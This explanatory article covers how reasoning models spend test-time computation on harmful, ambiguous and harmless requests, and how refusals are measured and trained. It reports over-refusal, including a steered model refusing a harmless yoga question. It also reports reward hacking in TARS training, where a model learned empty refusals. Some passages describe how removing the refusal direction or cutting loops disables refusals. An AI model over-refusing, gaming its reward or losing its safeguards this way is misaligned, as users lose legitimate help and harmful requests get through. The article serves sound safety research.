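# How AI models allocate test-time computation across benign and dangerous requests

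## What test-time computation is and how it varies between requests

Test-time computation is the computation that a trained AI model uses to answer a request, as distinct from the computation used to train it. A current language model may answer a simple factual question immediately but write many pages of working before it answers a hard mathematics question. Some models can also run more or fewer of their internal stages for each word. Engineers built this flexibility to save time and money and to get hard problems right. It also applies to dangerous requests, where the amount of computation may affect whether the model refuses, gives real help, or turns away someone who had a good reason to ask.

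### Tokens, layers and reasoning traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the model turns the text so far into lists of numbers, one for each token, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, transforms the result and passes it to the next layer. The lists at any point in the stack are the model's internal state. The probabilities for the next token are softmax(W·d), where d is the internal state after the final layer, W is a table of learned weights and softmax is a function that turns scores into probabilities that add up to one (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022, *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The model therefore can't produce token 50 until token 49 has been picked, which is a major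 reason generation is slow (Khoshnoodi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey of Accelerated Generation Techniques in Large Language Models*).

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before its answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, produced by the same layers as any others, and a special token separates it from the answer. Because each new token can draw on everything already in the trace, the model can write down an intermediate result and use or correct it later. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long.

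Two quantities can vary between requests: the number of thinking tokens and the number of layers the model runs for each token. Total computation is roughly the number of tokens, including the answer, multiplied by the layers run per token. A hypothetical 40-layer model needs 200 × 40 = 8,000 layer runs to produce a 200-token answer. Adding a 5,000-token reasoning trace before the answer raises the total to 208,000, or 26 times as many, and running only half the layers for each token reduces that to 104,000. (A long trace takes more computation than this estimate suggests, since each new token has more earlier text to process.) A model can run fewer layers through early exit, which reads out the prediction before all the layers have run, or layer skipping, which leaves out chosen layers and still runs later ones. A recurrent-depth model, which applies the same block of layers several times,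 can use fewer repetitions, or loops.

### Who sets the amount

The model has the most direct influence on the length of its trace, because it produces the token that ends the trace, and training shapes when that token becomes likely. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, a model may answer a simple question with no trace but produce a long one for tricky debugging. OpenAI likewise describes its models as using fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

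Outside evidence on how well models match effort to difficulty is less favorable than the companies' own descriptions. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget per exam. Harder questions received more tokens, but the rank correlation between difficulty and tokens (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was only 0.33 with five questions and 0.11 with twenty. Position mattered more in longer exams. With twenty questions, later questions tended to receive fewer tokens (a correlation of −0.48). Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once they start a question and do not set computation aside for it beforehand. A single request involves no such competition for tokens, so the result does not apply directly, but it is still a reason not to treat a long trace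 as proof that the model identified a hard request in advance.

Developers who build on a model can set a reasoning budget, either as a limit or target for thinking tokens or as an effort setting such as low, medium or high. OpenAI's effort settings run from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. Anthropic treats effort as soft guidance, and its one hard limit covers thinking and answer together. Google Cloud provides thinking levels for Gemini 3 and a token limit for older models, which by default adjust their own thinking up to a ceiling of 8,192 tokens. OpenAI warns that a request can reach a hard limit before the model finishes thinking, so the developer pays for the thinking but gets no visible answer. Users also have some influence. On most Claude models, asking in a message for careful thought or a direct answer changes how readily the model thinks.

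Operators of the system that serves the model can also change the amount of computation without the user knowing. *Harnessing the Reasoning Economy* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, covers methods that predict a token budget for each query from its difficulty, before the model has written anything. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, propose a rule that stops the reasoning partway through if the model's confidence is high enough or the problem looks unsolvable. Both thresholds are set to keep the error rate under a target that the operator chooses. Operators can also control depth. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, describe an ordinary deployment in which an operator lowers the loop count to meet a cost or speed target, tests the result for quality and does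 not repeat the safety tests.

### From Adaptive Computation Time to reasoning models

Variable computation began as a way to improve efficiency. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) starts from the observation that the time it takes to state a problem has little to do with the thought it takes to solve it. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, and Graves let the network repeat its update several times at a single step. After each repetition, a small extra output called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1. The network stops repeating the update when the sum of these numbers reaches 0.99.

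Suppose the halting unit gives 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.4. The running total goes 0.3, 0.8, 1.2, so the network stops after three repetitions. Its output is a weighted average of the three intermediate outputs, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and the 0.2 still needed to make one. Left alone, such a network would tend to go on for as long as possible, because more steps mean fewer errors. Graves therefore put a price on computation in the quantity that training minimises:

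total loss = prediction error + τ × (repetitions + remainder)

The bracketed term is summed over the whole sequence. In the example, the step contributes 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 units, and τ is the penalty per unit. Graves had to choose τ by hand, and the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to it.

One of his tests, parity, was to decide whether a list of 64 elements contained an odd number of ones. Networks without the method were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the method and a low enough penalty for extra steps, the average error fell below 5%. On text from Wikipedia the gain in accuracy was small, but the network spent more steps at spaces between words and at the ends of sentences, where the next character is harder to predict.

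Early exit brought the idea to large language models. Schuster and colleagues let a model stop at an intermediate layer for tokens on which it was already confident, and generated text up to three times as fast in summarisation, translation and question answering. Their method lets an operator set a statistically guaranteed limit on how far the faster output departs from the full model's text, or on how much worse it scores against reference answers.

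Reasoning models changed the aim from using less computation on easy inputs to using more on hard ones. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. That same month, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way to set the length of a reasoning trace from outside the model. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the token that ends it, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. To lengthen one, the software blocks that token and adds the word "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning. In the paper's example, a model has counted two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. When made to continue, it rereads the word and finds three.

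Forcing longer traces raised their model's score on a set of 30 competition problems from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two correct answers. Accuracy levelled off after about six forced continuations, and blocking the end of the trace too often could make the model repeat itself. Budget forcing has mattered more as an experimental tool. When a model ends its own traces, their lengths differ partly because the requests differ, so comparing long traces with short ones mixes the effect of thinking with the effect of the request. Forcing the length on a fixed set of requests removes this confound.

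Researchers have consistently judged ways of allocating test-time computation by accuracy relative to the computation used. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compares strategies by their performance for a given compute budget, using more than thirty billion tokens generated by eight open models on four reasoning datasets, and reports that no strategy was best everywhere. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists as a risk of adaptive methods that errors in judging difficulty leave hard inputs with too little computation. Tests of this kind can reveal a wrong sum or a garbled summary, but not whether a model has stopped refusing requests it should refuse, because sets of mathematics problems and news articles contain almost no such requests.

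### Refusals and how researchers count them

After its main training, a model continues text and has no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected examples, to teach it to help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also include refusals unrelated to safety, where the request is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do.

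Three measures describe the result. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that receive real help. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Azizi and colleagues define the refusal gap as the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. Each invented model below receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Invented model | Harmful: refused | Harmful: given real help | Harmless: refused | Refusal gap |
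|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |
| B, refuses nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| C, tells most requests apart | 90 | 7 | 10 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |

Model A has a perfect score on harmful compliance but is useless, while model B helps with everything, including harmful requests. Both have a gap of zero because the gap measures only how differently a model treats harmful and harmless requests, and neither model treats them differently. Model C gave neither a refusal nor real help on three harmful requests, perhaps replying vaguely or off topic, so harmful compliance can't be calculated by subtracting refusals from the total. The gap can also mislead on its own. A model that refuses 95 harmful and 55 harmless requests has a gap of 0.40, and so does one that refuses 45 harmful and 5 harmless requests, though the risks they pose are very different.

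Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method doesn't detect harmful content, so they also had a separate model grade each answer for safety. Cutting computation makes grading harder. Azizi and colleagues found that models running few loops often produce on-topic text that neither refuses nor says anything useful, which an automatic grader can misclassify as harmful help. They removed such text before scoring.

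### Probes and the refusal direction

Researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal state, to find out what information the model had when it answered, which counting answers doesn't show. They run the model on requests already labelled harmful or harmless, record its internal state at some layer, and train the classifier to predict the label from it. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every harmful request above every harmless one gets 1.

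*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a high score shows that the information is present in the model's internal state but not whether the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something other than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on a small Gemma model scored 98.8% on data like its training set but 7.5% on HarmBench, an unfamiliar collection of harmful requests. The suspected reason is that such probes pick up surface patterns in the wording.

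To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe the model's behaviour. Work on the refusal direction was influential because it did this. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged these points for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and used the direction from one average to the other as a candidate. In 13 open chat models, removing a single direction made refusals of harmful requests far rarer. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

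Later work has kept the finding but complicated it. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in one model and found them clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated ones). Yet steering the model along any of them had much the same effect: refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends this separation to GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning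 model, where the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.16, though the evidence there is correlational.

The single-direction account of refusal fits reasoning models less well. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), removing the refusal direction raised harmful compliance in all four reasoning models tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%, so whatever produces refusals is harder to separate from the rest of their reasoning.

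## Why a dangerous request is not always a difficult one

Safety-relevant difficulty is the amount of computation a model needs to decide correctly whether and how to answer a request. The "how" matters because a model often has options other than full help or refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) notes that a model can answer some biology and cybersecurity questions safely at a general level, even if a fuller answer could help someone do harm.

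Difficulty in this sense depends on the model as well as the request. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied guard models, which are separate models that check requests and answers for harm, and called a case hard if a small guard model got it wrong and one about eight times larger got it right. Only 5.27% of the cases in one test set were hard by this definition. One was a question about the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game "Hitman", which the small model judged harmful.

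The small model alone had an F1 score of 0.67, and the larger model alone scored 0.71. (F1 combines missed harm and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) An ideal system that used the larger model only on the hard cases would have scored 0.81. The larger model alone scored lower than this because it made some mistakes that the small one avoided, so extra computation doesn't improve every decision.

### Four requests compared

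It is easy to confuse safety-relevant difficulty with how harmful a request is, how hard the task would be to carry out, or how long the answer would be. The ratings below are rough judgments, but they show how much a single request can vary across these four properties.

| Request | Harm if answered | Difficulty of the task | Length of a full answer | Safety-relevant difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
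| A blunt request for instructions for a mass-casualty weapon | Extreme | High | Long | Very low |
| The question about disposing of a body in "Hitman" | None | Low | Short | Low to moderate |
| A polite request for a notice asking a bank's customers to confirm their passwords | Serious | Low | Short | Moderate to high |
| A hard mathematics problem | None | Very high | Long | Very low |

The weapon request is the most dangerous of the four and one of the easiest to decide. In its published guidelines for Claude, Anthropic lists serious help with such weapons among a few absolute limits. It wants Claude to rule out actions that cross these limits without weighing their possible benefits, much as an ethical person rejects certain actions without overthinking it. For most other requests, the guidelines call for weighing benefits against harms, with the probability and severity of harm as separate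 factors.

The "Hitman" question contains alarming words, which the model has to identify as references to a game. The bank notice has harmless wording, so the model has to infer the danger from how someone is likely to use the text. Other harmful requests are harder still because the signs of intent are spread across a long context. The mathematics problem may need thousands of thinking tokens, but the model uses none of them to decide whether to help.

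A longer reasoning trace may reflect a longer answer rather than a harder request. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to reason about safety and measured the length of its reasoning traces on several categories of risky request. The traces averaged 290 tokens for hate speech and 457 for advice that calls for a qualified professional. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model thinks less about clear-cut harm. But the answers were also longer for the advice requests, averaging 609 tokens compared with 165 for hate speech, so some of the extra thinking may have gone into planning them.

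### Two arguments about where to spend computation

The case for thinking longer about dangerous requests has three premises:

1. A mistake on a dangerous request does more damage than a mistake on an ordinary one.
2. Longer thinking makes mistakes less likely.
3. The extra tokens cost little compared with the damage they could prevent.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the third is plausible for severe harms, but the second is the weakest. If a model already refuses nearly every blunt request for a weapon, thinking longer can prevent almost no further mistakes. The model also has to recognise a request as dangerous before it can give it extra thought, and with a blunt request, that recognition is most of the decision. The argument is stronger when the model can tell that a subject is dangerous but not whether the particular request is. For example, a detailed question about how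 a virus spreads could come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack.

The rival argument is that models should think longer about uncertain requests:

1. Extra thinking is worth its cost only if it could improve the decision.
2. It is most likely to do so when the model is unsure and further reasoning could turn up something relevant.
3. A very harmful request may leave the model in no doubt, and a harmless one may leave it in a great deal.

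Kim and colleagues designed their training with this pattern in mind, and *SafeThinker* (2026) uses it in a defence. A quick classifier labels requests as benign, harmful or uncertain. The system refuses the harmful ones immediately with a standard message and reserves step-by-step reasoning for the uncertain ones.

One objection to allocating extra compute by a model's uncertainty is that the model can be confident and wrong. A harmful request in innocent wording may raise no doubt, and it would then get no extra compute. In the SafeRoute experiments, sending a case to the larger guard model whenever the small one was unsure identified the hard cases poorly, with an average F1 of 0.35 across six test sets. A separate classifier, trained to predict where only the larger model would be right, reached 0.50. Even if a small model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, it doesn't show which of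 the model's mistakes a larger one would correct.

Reasoning also can't remove every uncertainty about a request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building explosives, and the model can't tell which by reasoning about the sentence. It can still work out an answer that would be acceptable in all three cases, or a question that would help to separate them. An ambiguous request is therefore difficult only to the extent that more computation improves the response.

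### A worked example with Wald's sequential test

A simple calculation illustrates how much ambiguity and stakes might each matter, though it does not describe how any real model works. It uses the method from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) for choosing between two hypotheses while evidence is still arriving.

Suppose a request is either harmful or harmless, with even odds. The model keeps a running total of the evidence as log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the request is harmful. The total starts at 0, and each reasoning step moves it towards the correct answer by d nats on average. (One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and 0.1 nats by about 1.1.) If the acceptable error rate is e in each direction, the model refuses once the total reaches ln((1 − e)/e) and helps once it reaches −ln((1 − e)/e).

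The model ends on the correct side with probability 1 − e and on the wrong side with probability e. On average, then, the total has moved (1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e)/e) towards the truth by the time the model stops. Dividing by the movement per step gives the number of steps:

expected steps ≈ (1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e)/e) / d

| Error tolerance (e) | Clear evidence (d = 1) | Weak evidence (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
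| 0.05 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 92 |

Evidence that is ten times weaker takes ten times as many steps. Making the error tolerance a hundred times stricter, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only about doubles the number of steps, because the evidence required grows with the logarithm of the odds. In this example, ambiguity increases the ideal amount of thinking much more than higher stakes do. The same logarithm appears in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026), which derives a rule for how many times to sample a model's answer before settling on one.

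In practice, helping someone build a weapon is far worse than refusing a student's harmless request. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) gives the general equations, which allow a different tolerance for each kind of error. With d = 1 and a tolerance of 5% for both errors, the model needs about 2.6 steps on average for either kind of request. If it may still wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests but may wrongly help with only 0.01% of harmful ones, the average rises to about 3.0 steps for a harmful request and 8.6 for a harmless one. The model now needs much more evidence to help than to refuse, so most of the extra thinking goes to harmless requests.

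Starting at even odds is unrealistic for blunt requests. If the wording alone puts the log odds at 5, or about 150 to 1, they already exceed the threshold of 2.9 for a 5% tolerance, and the model needs no further steps. The formula also ignores how far the log odds overshoot the threshold on the last step. Its figures for d = 1 are therefore somewhat too low, because each step is then large compared with the distance to the threshold.

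Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that each step brings new evidence. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, point out that the stages of a trace depend on one another. A model that restates its first impression for twenty steps gains no new evidence after the first. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that safety decisions are often settled early in the trace, which is a reason to doubt that later steps add much. The second is that the model stops when it is confident, but a real model may have learned to stop at a different point. Both assumptions need testing before anyone applies the example to real models.

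### Conformal Thinking as a real stopping rule

As d approaches zero, the expected number of steps grows without limit. A practical rule therefore needs a way to give up on cases like the firework question, where more thinking adds almost nothing. Conformal Thinking, which Wang and colleagues developed for mathematics and science problems, includes a way to do this.

At each paragraph break in the trace, the software adds a phrase that makes the model state its current answer, then measures the model's confidence in it. If confidence is above an upper threshold, the software stops the reasoning and accepts the answer. If confidence is below a lower threshold, the software abandons the problem. The lower threshold rises as the model uses up its tokens, so the model has to become more confident to keep going. In Wald's test, by contrast, crossing the lower boundary leads to accepting the opposite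 answer.

The upper threshold can accept a wrong answer, and the lower one can abandon a problem that the model would have solved. The penalty for abandoning a problem is the share of the model's answers from that point on that would have been correct. To keep errors under the operator's target, the method tests candidate thresholds on a validation set of problems with known answers. It adds a margin to the measured error rate because the set is small, then picks the thresholds that use the least compute while still meeting the target.

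With 50 validation problems, the error rate on new problems often exceeded the target when thresholds were chosen without the margin, but stayed below it when they were chosen with the margin. The method also kept errors under the target when the validation and test problems came from different fields, mathematics and science. It worked less well when the validation problems needed short traces and the test problems needed long ones, especially with the lower threshold.

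Lee, Han and Kim propose a rule that needs no validation set. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and keeps betting that the model's confidence will stay above its own recent trend. If confidence has no tendency to do so, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a number the operator chooses. A second gambler bets on falling confidence, and the software stops the reasoning when either gambler has enough money. On mathematics problems, the best version got 57% right with at most half the full number of tokens. The best result for Conformal Thinking was 44% with both thresholds and 54.5% with the upper one alone. The guarantee covers only the movement of the confidence signal, so a model that grew steadily more confident in a wrong decision would still stop and act on it.

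A safety version of either method would have to measure confidence in the decision about how to respond, which is harder than measuring confidence in the answer to a problem. Wang and colleagues kept to mathematics and science mainly because existing confidence signals don't work for deciding when to stop on less structured tasks.

A safety version of Conformal Thinking would also need a validation set labelled with correct decisions. The set would have to include ambiguous and disguised requests, which people may label differently. Harmful compliance and over-refusal would need separate error-rate targets, and so would the most severe harms, because a low average error rate can hide a high one in a small category.

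Strict targets would be hard to verify. In the worked example, cutting the error tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 only about doubles the steps per request. But showing with 95% confidence that a system errs on fewer than one in 10,000 harmful requests takes about 30,000 labelled examples with no mistakes. Even then, the result would apply only to requests similar to those tested, so it would not cover the different kinds of requests that attackers look for.

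The operator would also have to decide what happens when the system gives up. It can leave a mathematics problem unanswered, but leaving a safety-related request unanswered amounts to a refusal, and Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. A general answer, a clarifying question or a handover to a larger model might be better.

### What each argument predicts

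The two arguments lead to different predictions about the length of reasoning traces, if researchers compare tasks of similar difficulty with answers of similar length. If models follow the argument from danger, then among equally clear requests, those with worse consequences should get more thinking tokens. A blunt request for a nerve agent should produce a longer trace than a blunt request for help with shoplifting, and trace length should rise steadily with how harmful the requests look. If models follow the argument from uncertainty, those two traces should be about equally short. The longest traces should come from requests that could reasonably be answered or refused, so trace length would peak for requests that look moderately harmful.

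The two arguments also lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers force a model to think longer. If the argument from danger is right, the model should comply with fewer harmful requests, even blunt ones. Under the argument from uncertainty, compliance with blunt requests should hardly change, and the gains should come from ambiguous and disguised requests, including fewer refusals of legitimate ones. The worked example with lopsided stakes also implies that in dangerous fields such as virology, traces should lengthen most for legitimate questions.

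Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, directly varied how close a decision was. Six reasoning models and 1,854 people chose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Because every answer had this form, answer length could not explain differences in trace length. The models' traces were 51 to 306% longer when the two posts matched in their use of slurs. Pairs with no slurs took 109 to 1,009% more tokens, depending on the model, than pairs in which only one post had a racist slur. The models used fewer tokens on the more offensive pairs because the slur made the choice obvious, which fits the argument from uncertainty. But choosing between posts differs from deciding whether to help a user, and the experiment did not vary how much damage a wrong choice would do.

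Harmful requests that are worded innocently complicate any test based on trace length. A model that notices the possible harm should write a long trace, while one that misses it may write a short trace and comply. A short trace on a harmful request can therefore mean either that the model refused easily or that it never noticed the danger, and researchers need the final answer to tell which.

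## Whether models write longer reasoning for harmful or ambiguous requests

Models write longer responses to harmless requests than to harmful ones. Among responses to harmful requests, unsafe ones tend to be longer than safe ones. Both findings could arise just because refusals are shorter than full answers, so neither is much evidence of how long a model thinks before deciding whether to help.

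### Trace length and total length

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the lengths of responses to harmless and harmful requests that they collected for safety training. The responses came from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and from smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. In both families, responses to harmless requests were consistently longer, which Lee and colleagues attribute to more detailed reasoning traces.

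But their counts cover the whole response, and they handled the two kinds of request differently. They added an instruction to each harmful request, telling the model to refuse it because it was harmful. A guard model then discarded any response it classed as unsafe, which removed 0.2% to 12.9% of the responses to harmful requests, depending on the model. The instruction gave the models the right decision in advance, so response length doesn't measure how much thinking that decision takes.

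*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models on two collections of harmful requests, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and used a guard model to grade the responses. Unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones, and some were extremely long. These lengths include both the reasoning trace and the answer. In separate experiments, the R1 models became safer both when they skipped thinking and when they had to think longer, so longer thinking doesn't simply cause unsafe answers.

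Total response length can be a misleading measure of how much a model reasons. If a hypothetical model wrote 300 tokens of reasoning for every request, then added 50 tokens for a refusal or 600 for a full answer, its responses would total 350 or 900 tokens.

| Type of request | Share refused | Average trace | Average trace plus answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90% | 300 | 405 |
| Ambiguous | 50% | 300 | 625 |
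| Harmless | 5% | 300 | 873 |

Both findings hold for this model, even though its reasoning time is the same for every request. Its responses to harmless requests are more than twice as long as those to harmful ones. When it helps with a harmful request, its response is 900 tokens long, compared with 350 for a refusal.

Counting only the trace solves only part of the problem. Models also plan and draft their answers in the trace, so a decision to help can lengthen it too. When Jiang and colleagues graded the traces and answers of R1 models separately, 22% of the responses to StrongReject combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer, so harmful material can appear in a trace even if the model leaves it out of the answer. Subject matter also complicates the comparison, because a legal question needs more reasoning than a request for an insult, whether or not either is harmful.

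### Lengths of the trace alone

Results differ on whether long traces go with harmful answers, even among studies that separate the trace from the answer. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), a study of attacks on models, found that harmful answers followed longer traces. *D-REX* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for deceptive reasoning, divided each model's responses into five groups by trace length and found no consistent trend in harmful compliance from the shortest group to the longest.

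Differences between the requests could explain the disagreement. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the thinking tokens that Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, produced on two collections of harmful requests, and classified each sentence of its reasoning as related to safety or not. The last column below is a rough estimate calculated from their figures.

| Harmful requests | Thinking tokens | Harmful compliance | Safety share of trace when refused | Safety share when complied | Estimated safety tokens |
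|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, plain | 596 | 34% | 36.8% | 17.6% | 180 |
| SorryBench, disguised | 743 | 50% | 27.9% | 15.7% | 162 |
| StrataSword, open | 371 | 9% | 55.1% | 27.2% | 195 |
| StrataSword, indirect | 712 | 36% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 239 |
| StrataSword, complex | 1,096 | 58% | 24.8% | 6.4% | 155 |

Trace length and harmful compliance both rise with the complexity of the request. A study that pooled simple and complex requests would find that longer traces are associated with harmful answers, even if length made no difference among requests of the same complexity. If the requests in D-REX vary less in complexity, that could be why it found no trend.

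The estimate in the last column is the average trace length multiplied by the average of the two safety shares, weighted by how often the model refused or complied. It assumes that traces are about equally long whether the model refuses or complies. The trace nearly triples from open to complex requests, while the estimated safety part goes from 195 tokens to 239 and then down to 155. Most of the extra thinking seems to go into working out the task, and little into deciding whether to do it.

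Wei and colleagues argue that safety reasoning should grow with complexity, and support this with a simplified mathematical model. It represents a request as the average of one harmful concept, c₀, and k harmless ones:

x = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ) / (k + 1)

Suppose a detector w responds to the harmful concept and ignores the others. Its reading of the whole request is w·c₀/(k + 1), so the signal weakens as harmless concepts are added. Wei and colleagues prove that, in this model, the number of safety judgments needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to k. This resembles the earlier example with Wald's test, where weaker evidence required more steps. The proof depends on strong assumptions, including that the concepts are all independent directions and that a trace consists of separate judgments about them.

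Refused requests had a higher share of safety reasoning in every row, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that is already going to refuse will naturally write reasons for refusing. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that outcomes are mostly fixed early in the trace, which makes this explanation plausible.

Wei and colleagues also trained models with a reward for matching the detail of their safety reasoning to the complexity of the request, plus a general reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, Qwen3-1.7B's harmful compliance rate fell from 70.9% to 15.8%. The general reward alone reduced it to 22.3%, so matching the reasoning to the request accounts for only a small part of the improvement. By the end of training, the judge that assigned the rewards still rated only 22% of this model's safety reasoning as adequate.

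The table includes only harmful requests, so it can't show whether an equally complicated harmless request would get a trace just as long.

### Harmful and harmless versions of the same task

AgentHarm allows a closer comparison because it pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that differ only in intent. The tasks are for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out work in several steps. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) let models write general reasoning and an optional safety check before each action, and counted the tokens in each per turn. These are the results before any additional training.

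| Model | Harmless tasks: safety + other reasoning | Harmful tasks: safety + other reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 15 + 726 = 741 | 88 + 593 = 681 |
| Phi-4 | 37 + 105 = 142 | 57 + 85 = 142 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 + 24 = 33 | 17 + 36 = 53 |

Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the only reasoning model of the three, wrote 8% less reasoning per turn on harmful tasks than on harmless ones, and Phi-4 wrote the same amount on harmful and harmless tasks. In all three models, more of the reasoning on harmful tasks was about safety. This difference was clearest in Phi-4 after Agarwal and colleagues trained it to make better decisions about when to refuse. The trained model wrote 11 tokens about safety per turn on harmless tasks and 81 on harmful ones, but its total reasoning was similar, at 99 and 107 tokens.

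However, the labels do not reliably measure safety reasoning in every model. After the same training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used the separate safety check on only 0.1% of turns and put its safety reasoning in the general trace. It still refused 89% of the harmful tasks.

The harmful and harmless tasks are well matched, but before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking refused 86% of the harmful ones and 13% of the harmless ones. A refusal ends the task, so the average reasoning length for harmful tasks comes largely from opening turns. The average for harmless tasks includes many later turns, in which the model reads results and plans its next action. Those turns may need more or less reasoning for reasons unrelated to harm.

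### How TARS trains a model to vary its reasoning

Kim and colleagues tried to produce the pattern with TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), a method that trains a model to reason about each request before answering. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had not been trained to write reasoning traces.

The training begins with a round of supervised learning, in which the model imitates examples. Kim and colleagues collected four reasoning traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1 for each of 1,000 harmful requests, which left about 3,600 examples after they removed those with empty traces. The responses did not all have to be safe, because this stage was meant to teach the model the format and a habit of exploring different considerations. They made only three passes through the data, at a low learning rate, because heavier training made the model's responses too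 similar. That left the next stage fewer alternatives to learn from and produced a worse balance between safety and over-refusal.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each request, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Kim and colleagues used 2,000 requests and tried five mixtures, from 10% to 90% harmful. They split the rest evenly between ordinary instructions and what they call ambiguous prompts, which are harmless requests that models often refuse, such as one for a tutorial on making a clearly fictional parody account of a public figure. None of the ambiguous prompts is secretly harmful, so they cover only one kind of ambiguous request.

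The reward depends on the type of request. For harmful requests, an automatic moderation system scores the answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm, and the highest score determines the reward:

safety reward = 1 if the highest harm score is below 0.1; otherwise 1 − the highest harm score

An answer whose highest score is 0.3 therefore earns 0.7. For ordinary and ambiguous requests, a separate reward model scores how well the answer completes the task, also from 0 to 1. In both cases, the response earns nothing if it lacks the markers around the reasoning trace.

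Kim and colleagues needed both rewards because training on harmful requests alone had failed. In their early runs, the reward quickly reached its ceiling and response length fell sharply. The safety reward does not measure the quality of the reasoning trace, so "I'm sorry", an irrelevant remark or a blank answer earns 1, the same as a careful refusal with a long trace. A short refusal also leaves less for the moderation system to penalize. As a result, the model learned to refuse without reasoning, and it refused harmless requests as well.

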